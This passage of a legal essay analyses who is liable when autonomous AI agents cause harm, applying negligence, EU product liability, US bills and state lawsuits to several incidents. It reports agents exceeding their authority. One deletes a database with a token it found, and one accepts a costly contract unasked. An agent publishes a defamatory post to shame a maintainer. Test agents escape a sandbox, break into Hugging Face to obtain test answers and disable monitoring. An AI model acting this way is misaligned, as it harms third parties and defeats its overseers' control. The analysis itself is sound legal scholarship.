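In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because omitting a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. If there is a one in 500 chance that Rosa's agent will freeze a pipe over a cold weekend and cause $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $100. Telling the agent to keep the pipes above eight degrees takes ten seconds, so by this formula she should do it. The burden of watching the agent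 all weekend is far greater than $100, so she doesn't have to. The calculation applies only if a reasonable person in her position would have thought of the danger.

With AI agents, people can often predict that something will go wrong but not how. Two British cases about foreseeable harm that came about in an unexpected way are hard to reconcile. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendants liable, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), someone knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid, and a chemical reaction that nobody knew was possible made the liquid erupt over a worker. A splash had been foreseeable, but the English Court of Appeal held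 that an eruption was too different, and the employer was not liable.

The outcome often depends on how generally a court describes the harm. It was foreseeable that PocketOS's coding agent might damage some data, but hardly foreseeable that it would find a token in an unrelated file and delete a live database while fixing a login. Lior wants courts to describe such harms in general terms. Developers know that agents sometimes pursue goals their users did not intend, and they sell the agents anyway. A narrower description would let them argue that each new failure was unforeseeable. The American Restatement of torts leaves the choice to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts. California took a position similar to Lior's when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that an attack by the company's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

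Treating "the agent might do something harmful" as foreseeable enough for negligence does not turn negligence into strict liability, because the claimant must still identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Foreseeing harm in general justifies general precautions. PocketOS could keep a recent backup elsewhere, and Railway could delay deletions, without predicting the agent's exact actions. But nobody can be expected to guard against a particular sequence of actions that they had no reason to imagine.

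Careful people will therefore still cause accidents for which nobody is liable in negligence. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. For the violin maker it probably isn't, but ordinary life also produces harms for which nobody pays. The case for stricter rules is stronger where a careful human delegate would have avoided the harm, because replacing that person with an agent then makes the victim worse off.

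### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 only stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy. If the violin maker sued Rosa there, Rosa could still argue that she had taken reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else had burst the pipe, or that another party was partly to blame. If she had been careful, she would probably win.

AB 316 mainly prevents defendants from arguing that the agent's choice broke the chain of causation, an argument the UKJT also rejected with its comparison to a child with matches. It does not make anyone responsible who was not already. The statute may be hard to apply because defendants may still be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and a competent lawyer can often recast the claim that the agent acted by itself in those terms.

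### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI that customers use over the internet. A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

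A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product and its ability to keep learning after release. The company that sells an agent under its own name is the manufacturer. The company that supplied the model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. Neither can exclude this liability by contract.

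The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The court then presumes it unless the company rebuts the presumption.

Control still matters when a court decides whether a manufacturer is liable for a defect that arose after the product was put on the market. A kettle's manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after that point. With software, that defence fails if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still within the manufacturer's control. A product is within the manufacturer's control if, for example, the manufacturer can still supply updates. An agent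 that runs on its maker's servers is therefore likely to stay within the maker's control for as long as the service lasts. The test concerns control over the product's condition, so it does not matter whether anyone at the company could have stopped the agent when it caused harm.

A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was within the manufacturer's control, though member states can restrict this defence. An AI developer might argue that no test could have revealed that its agent would switch off the heating in a frost. Whether this argument succeeds again depends on how generally a court describes the defect, because it is already well known that agents sometimes choose extreme means. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

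The directive's biggest limitation is that it covers only some kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Property used exclusively for work does not count, and neither does data used for professional purposes. If the cases discussed so far had happened in the EU and each agent had been defective, the directive would have applied as follows.

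| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Heyneman's payment to the organisers | No, because it is a purely financial loss |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No, because the victim is a company |
| Certa's stolen exam answers | No, for the same reason |
| The violin maker's own stock | No, because it is used only for work |
| An amateur player's violin, left in the workshop for repair | Yes |
| Money paid by a customer after a false threat of arrest | No, unless the threat caused a recognised psychological illness |
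| An injury to a patient from a faulty diagnostic tool | Yes |

The directive is therefore strict about older kinds of harm, such as injuries and fires, but covers few of the losses that agents with email accounts and payment cards are likely to cause.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these. It covered fault-based claims under national law, which can include financial losses. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, the court would have presumed that the breach caused it. For private users, the presumption would have applied only if they had interfered with how the system operated, or had been required and able to set its operating conditions and failed to do so. This was a control test, and its result for Rosa might have depended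 on whether anyone had required her to set a minimum temperature.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Each member state's negligence law now governs most claims about agents that lose people's money.

### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration has also chosen liability, though mainly to avoid writing new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new regulation. At the end of September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’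 AI agents*, 2026).

Bessent's own reasoning relies on control. In an interview described in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026), he refused to give AI companies a "liability shield", saying "They can slow down any time they want to." He held OpenAI's management responsible for an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He places control with the people who decide whether to build and test such systems, which seems right for a developer's internal tests but is less helpful when a customer has deployed the agent.

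Victims who want to sue may have no claim under existing law. Stanciuc quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who fears that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Victims may also not know whether to sue the model's developer or its deployer. The White House's new AI task force told companies in October to report incidents and repair any harm, but this warning does not give victims a right to sue.

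In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports liability but objects to treating it as a reason not to regulate. The objection is fair because liability and regulation often work together. Courts use safety rules to decide what reasonable care requires, and under the EU directive, breaking one can lead a court to presume that a product was defective. Damages are also paid only after the harm, and a company that has caused very great harm may be unable to pay them.

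### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to change the law those lawsuits would depend on. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of a Senate hearing on 30 September. It would amend the main federal hacking statute, which requires intent and so fits agents poorly. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for operators and developers. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims.

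Nadia would still be innocent if all she had done was give her agent a practice test, because she knew of no such danger. But Certa could sue the developer if the developer had left out reasonable safeguards. This division is sensible for compensation but harsher as criminal law, because "should have known" could expose a careless developer to prosecution. Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

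Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Strangers like the violin maker would not have to show that anyone had been careless, so the bill comes closer than the other proposals to closing the gap for them. The law professor Paul Ohm also urged senators to adopt strict liability for developers.

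The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, treats AI systems as products and creates a federal right to sue over them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates one for personal or commercial purposes, which would include Heyneman and Rosa. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers may be liable for misusing or modifying a system without permission, but can ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent.

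Another draft, by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. It would also override state regulatory frameworks for AI, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Whether a law like AB 316 would survive depends on the final wording.

Strict liability for developers also has drawbacks. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The push into customers' businesses is plausible because a developer that has to pay for its customers' accidents may prefer to do the work itself, where it can supervise the agent. Open-source development could suffer because a developer cannot supervise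 a model that anyone can download, and may have no revenue to pay damages.

Developers could also use contracts to pass the cost on. The Future of Life Institute says they already shift liability this way to smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the model. Its separate model bill on product liability would void such terms (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, likewise recommends that Congress consider limiting powerful developers' use of indemnities, which are promises by one company to cover another's liability. Without such limits, a statute could make Shortwave's model supplier liable for an accident while a clause in their contract made Shortwave pay.

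The same product liability bill rules out the defence that an AI "acted on its own", but directs courts to consider human control mechanisms when deciding whether a model was defective. A developer that sold an agent without a working stop button could therefore be liable on that basis, even if nobody would have been available to press it.

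## Three incidents judged by each test

In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman gave an agent a loose goal and went to bed. In February, an anonymous programmer was running a coding agent with very little supervision when it published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Heyneman was using somebody else's product, the programmer had configured the agent personally, and OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. The control tests therefore apply to different parties in each case.

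### The sponsorship in Davos

The organisers' best claim relies on the instrument rule, which treats the agent's messages as Heyneman's own. They would have to prove that a reasonable person in their position would have read those messages as accepting the price. The claim would fail if they knew or should have known that the acceptance was a mistake. It might also fail if the court borrowed from the law of authority and found that Heyneman had done nothing to make such a large commitment look authorised.

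The other tests give the organisers very little. Under the creative control test, nobody would be to blame. Vicarious liability covers civil wrongs, and making a promise one cannot keep is not usually a civil wrong. A prosecutor would need to show that someone made the promise dishonestly, and Heyneman did not know about it. Under a test modelled on command responsibility, Heyneman had the power to stop the agent but no warning, and he told the organisers that he could not pay once he found out.

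The organisers can therefore probably hold Heyneman liable under contract law, and nobody else. Whether Heyneman can pass some of the loss on to Shortwave is a separate dispute, which depends on what happened during the night.

### Yao's four questions

Yao offers a method for disputes of this kind. A court would classify the particular step that caused the harm, not the whole incident, by putting four questions to the interaction log:

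1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? It does so if the step is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

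If the step was a means to the user's goal but the user had not authorised it, Yao compares the agent to a contractor, and the user is responsible only for means they controlled or knowingly approved. If the step was not a means to that goal, even indirectly, the agent has substituted a goal of its own, and Yao applies the law on frolics. If the step crossed a high-risk boundary, the system should have asked first, but that does not determine whether the contractor comparison or the law on frolics applies.

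Heyneman set a goal, and buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way to get into a conference. Accepting the price also had legal consequences, and nothing suggests that the agent asked him first. Whether it had permission is harder to judge. The agent was allowed to send messages, and accepting the price took only a message, so it technically stayed within its permissions, but Heyneman presumably did not mean to allow that one. Yao accepts that someone may authorise broad outreach while wanting only meetings or a speaking slot, and that the usual language about authority can then support either conclusion. If the log contained nothing from Heyneman about money, the court would still have to decide what his silence meant.

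The answers would not affect the organisers' claim much either, because the organisers never saw the log. They could rely only on what the agent told them and what Heyneman had led them to believe.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao also proposes a standard of care, the "Reasonable Agent" standard. Despite its name, it judges how the developer designed the product and not how the agent behaved. It has four requirements:

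- **Verification gates.** Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it plans to do and waits for the user to agree.
- **Epistemic transparency.** When people might rely on the agent's advice, the interface shows them its sources and how uncertain it is.
- **Runtime grounding.** During a long task, the system checks from time to time that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. It might renew permissions, limit the number of tool calls or have a separate program review the work.
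- **Forensic logging.** Whoever controls the recording keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

In the Davos case, the verification gate matters most. Stopping before accepting the price would have delayed the agent by a few hours, and Heyneman could have refused in the morning. Transparency is less relevant because he was not relying on the agent's advice. A grounding check might not have caught the problem, since the agent was still trying to get him into the event. If Tasklet had no gate for commitments made by message, Shortwave fell short of the standard.

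Yao argues that judges could apply the standard without machine-learning expertise because they would only need to check whether specific features exist. But a feature can exist and still work badly. If Tasklet had asked Heyneman to approve every text message, he might soon have approved them without reading them, as most of Anthropic's testers did with a dangerous command. Yao concedes that users may get used to approval gates and that researchers still need to test the standard. A court would therefore have to assess how well the gate worked, and would probably need experts to do so.

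Some users switch the gates off, which Yao would count against them if they understood the risk and agreed to something specific. A general instruction to act alone would not excuse a developer whose agent takes steps with serious legal consequences. This seems fair to Heyneman, who is not reported to have agreed to let the agent sign contracts before going to bed.

### When the party at fault holds the log

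The company most likely to be sued often controls the main evidence. Yao acknowledges this conflict of interest and answers it with rules of evidence. If a log is missing, incomplete or suspiciously selective, the court can assume that the missing records would have hurt the party that controlled the logging, or require that party to prove its case. Yao would also treat poor logging as evidence of a defective design.

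That answer works reasonably well for Davos. The agent ran on Shortwave's service, so Shortwave probably had the fullest record, and Heyneman could sue the company. The businessman in Switzerland had every message the agent sent him, which may be enough to prove the contract. But only the log would show what Heyneman asked for and whether any warning appeared on his screen.

A complete log can also be misleading. Yao's question about means and ends relies partly on the agent's stated subgoals, which may be no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's confession. Courts should give more weight to records of what the agent did than to its explanations.

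Yao's answer works much less well when the person holding the log is anonymous, as in the case of the coding agent.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun used GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, to propose a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he rejected the change because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and because he had written up this task so that a beginner could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the change was not worth making anyway.

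The agent responded with a link to a post on its own blog that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh calls it defamatory and thinks it was meant to shame him into accepting the code. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually when the commenters had followed a link to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion.

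A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to reconstruct the agent's movements from public GitHub data. According to a follow-up on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern shows that no human was doing the work by hand, but somebody could still have sent the agent a message that night.

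About a week later, the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement quoted by The Shamblog, they called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog frequently about its work. The agent ran on OpenClaw, with its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared.

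The operator also published the agent's personality file, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reprints. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right, to push back when necessary and to champion free speech. It banned leaking private information and being "an asshole", and allowed everything else. It also invited the agent to edit the file, so the published version may differ from the one in use on the night of the attack.

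The operator apologised in case the experiment had harmed Shambaugh, but did not explain why they had left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. Shambaugh believes the operator's claim that the attack was unplanned.

### Who published the post?

If Shambaugh sued for defamation, he would have to show that the defendant published the post and that it contained a false statement of fact that damaged his reputation. A court might treat an accusation of prejudice as opinion rather than fact. In the United States, he would normally also have to prove that the defendant was at least careless.

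In its draft statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce distinguished people who create defamatory material from people who spread material created by others, and asked which group the maker of an autonomous AI belongs to. According to Mishcon de Reya, the test in the final statement is whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. This depends heavily on the facts, but the Taskforce thinks the answer is more likely to be yes if the person manually reviews the output before publication, or deliberately uses the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business.

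The operator did not read the post, and the project was apparently not a business. But these two facts are only indications, and the operator had told the agent to blog frequently and to answer comments without asking. In ordinary language, that is authorising publication, even though the operator did not authorise this particular post. A court should probably reach the same result, because otherwise operators could protect themselves by not reading what their agents post.

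The instrument rule also identifies the operator, and does so more directly because it treats the post as the operator's own statement, but it does not prove that the operator was careless. Shambaugh describes the attack as the first case of its kind, and OpenClaw had been available for only about two weeks, so the operator could argue that nobody would have expected it. But the operator had told an agent to hold strong opinions, push back and publish without review, and it was foreseeable that such an agent might publish something unfair about a real person. The operator did not need to foresee an attack on a Matplotlib maintainer in particular. Operators who give such instructions now have even less excuse.

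Under employment law, the agent looks like a contractor because the operator left it free to choose its projects and replies. But the personality file contained quite detailed instructions on manner, which is more typical of an employer. Either way, the operator is not vicariously liable, because the agent cannot commit a wrong.

Command responsibility fits the six days after the post better than the night before it. Nobody had warned the operator about an attack before the post, but afterwards the agent told them about negative feedback, and they replied only that it should act more professionally. The agent posted a comment arguing that operators cannot correct an agent the way a boss can correct or dismiss a subordinate. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused, and the agent overlooked that the operator could have switched it off.

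English defamation law also holds people responsible for what they leave in place. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), the Court of Appeal held that those in charge of a golf club could be publishers of an anonymous verse because they had left it on the clubhouse wall, although most of the judges did not find the verse defamatory. The operator could likewise have taken the blog post down. The argument for blaming the operator for leaving it up became weaker once Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record.

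The operator would not be to blame under the creative control test, because they chose none of the post's words. But as with Mara's poster, not choosing the words is no defence to defamation.

Yao would divide the incident into stages. The agent begins like a contractor when the operator delegates the work, moves towards a frolic when it writes the attack, and crosses a high-risk boundary when it publishes without confirmation. It is doubtful that the second stage fits. If the post was an attempt to shame Shambaugh into accepting the code, it was a means to the operator's goal, however nasty, and so not a frolic by Yao's own definition. A frolic would free the operator from liability and leave the developer liable.

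The developer is hard to identify in this case. OpenClaw is free software that the operator ran and configured, and the companies behind the models each saw only part of the agent's activity. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that the Taskforce would consider treating a model's developer as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. A model company that cannot delete a blog post has little of that ability. GitHub could have removed the post, but American law largely protects websites that host other people's posts. English law gives website operators a similar defence, but it assumes there is a "poster" they can contact. It is unclear who that would be when an agent writes the post.

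Several tests therefore point to the operator, but Shambaugh would first have to find out who that is. A court can draw conclusions from a missing log only against a party to the case. Shambaugh contrasts the agent with the technology site Ars Technica, whose article on the incident included quotations from him that an AI had invented. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and readers knew whom to criticise. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable, let people trace agents to their owners and require platforms to enforce this.

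### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on the models got out. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California alleges that the incident involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

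OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that customers use.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. If so, their goal was to do well at a task OpenAI had given them, but they used means OpenAI had not chosen.

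The agents were clearly OpenAI's instrument, because OpenAI built them, ran them and set the task. Yao's questions are therefore less useful here, as there is no separate user or deployer to share the loss. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI entered its servers. But to win damages for an intentional wrong, it would need to show that somebody at OpenAI meant the agents to go there, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone did.

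A prosecutor would have the same difficulty. OpenAI's staff presumably intended the agents to break into computers, but only those set up as targets for the test. As in Nadia's case, the English offence requires that the person know the access is unauthorised, and OpenAI could authorise attacks on its own test machines. The case would be much stronger if a member of staff had noticed the break-in and deliberately let it continue.

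Vicarious liability is more useful against OpenAI than against Heyneman or the anonymous operator, because OpenAI has employees. If an employee carelessly set up the isolated environment or ignored an alert, OpenAI would be liable for that negligence, and nobody would have to decide whether software can commit a wrong. Hugging Face would still have to prove the carelessness and show that the law compensates losses like its own, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion.

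Under the command responsibility test, much depends on what OpenAI's staff knew during those two and a half days and what they had learned from earlier tests. California says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but disclosed only 27 to the public. Those before July would count as warnings. Boone also reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If agents did this during a break-in, supervisors might not have had effective control at the time, and a court would have to look at the earlier decision to rely on monitoring that the agents could switch off. The creative control test is irrelevant to the break-in because nobody is claiming credit for it.

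A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would decide such cases by comparing AI systems to animals, according to *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026). The group asks how dangerous a system is and whether a person or organisation can answer for it. A city's unreliable chatbot is like a Pomeranian, and a system that prioritises emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but has an owner. Widely copied open-source models are like foxes. Dangerous systems without meaningful human oversight or anyone clearly responsible are like wolves, and Farrar presents the break-in as one version of this danger.

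By the group's own criteria, though, the agents at Hugging Face look more like pit bulls that got loose. OpenAI had lost control of them, but everybody soon knew whose they were. The anonymous coding agent did less damage and is closer to a fox, since nobody could trace it to an owner who would answer for it.

### What California has to prove

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. But the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance rather than on negligence. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares.

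These claims avoid most of the problems with control because the complaint is about what OpenAI itself did: developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and telling the public that it took safety seriously. Bonta does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, or that the agents' acts count as the company's own. A loss of control even helps the state's deception claim, because the less control OpenAI had over its agents, the more misleading any reassurance about its safeguards would have been.

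Control may still matter for the nuisance claim. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against the opioid manufacturer Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. California's courts have been more receptive to such claims. In *People v ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld much of a judgment against paint makers over lead paint in old houses, because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI's position on control is weaker than that of the drug or paint makers, since the agents were still in its own test. It has a better argument that a break-in at one private company did not interfere with a right of the whole community. Bonta responds that the company's practices put critical infrastructure and the public at risk.

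The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more. None of this would directly pay for Hugging Face's losses.

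OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. The complaint about the state's choice of defendant is fair, but it would be a weak defence to a negligence claim. If every lab knew of the problem, OpenAI can hardly deny that it knew too. And in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although most of the industry did without them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

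A coalition of other states, including Pennsylvania, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI says the models escaped from a test. A claim that depends on what the company knew is easier to prove if it chose to release a model than if it failed to contain one.

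Florida's earlier lawsuit, which concerns ChatGPT and not the break-in, makes a wider range of claims. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit, filed in June, includes claims of deceptive practices, public nuisance, negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The strict liability claim needs no proof of carelessness. Suing Altman personally raises the question of how much the person in charge could have known and prevented, as *Park* did for the president of a supermarket chain. California has sued only the two organisations, so it does not have to answer that question.

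### The tests compared

| Test | Control required | Mental element | Effect of a looser instruction | Typical gap | Typical misplaced blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument rule in civil law | Choosing to use the program | None for most contracts; other wrongs keep their own requirements | Little for contracts; makes intention or knowledge harder to prove for other wrongs | A lie that no human knew about | A user bound by a deal far outside the task |
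| Instrument rule in criminal law | Using the agent to carry out the crime | Usually intention or knowledge | The user is less likely to be guilty | A crime that nobody intended | A hired human who is the only person the police can find |
| Vicarious liability | In the US, a right to direct how the work is done; in the UK, one factor among several | None for the employer; the worker must have committed a wrong | Lowers the user's liability if courts treat the agent as a contractor; otherwise changes little | Harm by an agent whose user and developer were both careful | If extended to AI, a user who pays for an accident that a careful human would also have caused |
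| Command responsibility | Actual ability to prevent or punish | Knowledge or sufficient warning; for military commanders at the ICC, "should have known" | None directly, though the agent may be harder to supervise | No subordinate who can commit a crime, or a supervisor who gave up control | A supervisor with a stop button and no time to use it |
| Creative control | Determining the expression in the work | None | The user loses authorship and, if courts used the test for blame, would escape liability too | Any harmful output that nobody determined | A user who wrote detailed prompts, blamed for something the model added |
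| The Taskforce's publication test | Taking part in the publication or authorising it | None for publication itself; defamation law may add one | Little, if the user told the agent to publish | A hobbyist who reads nothing before it appears | An employee who had to approve too many posts to read them |
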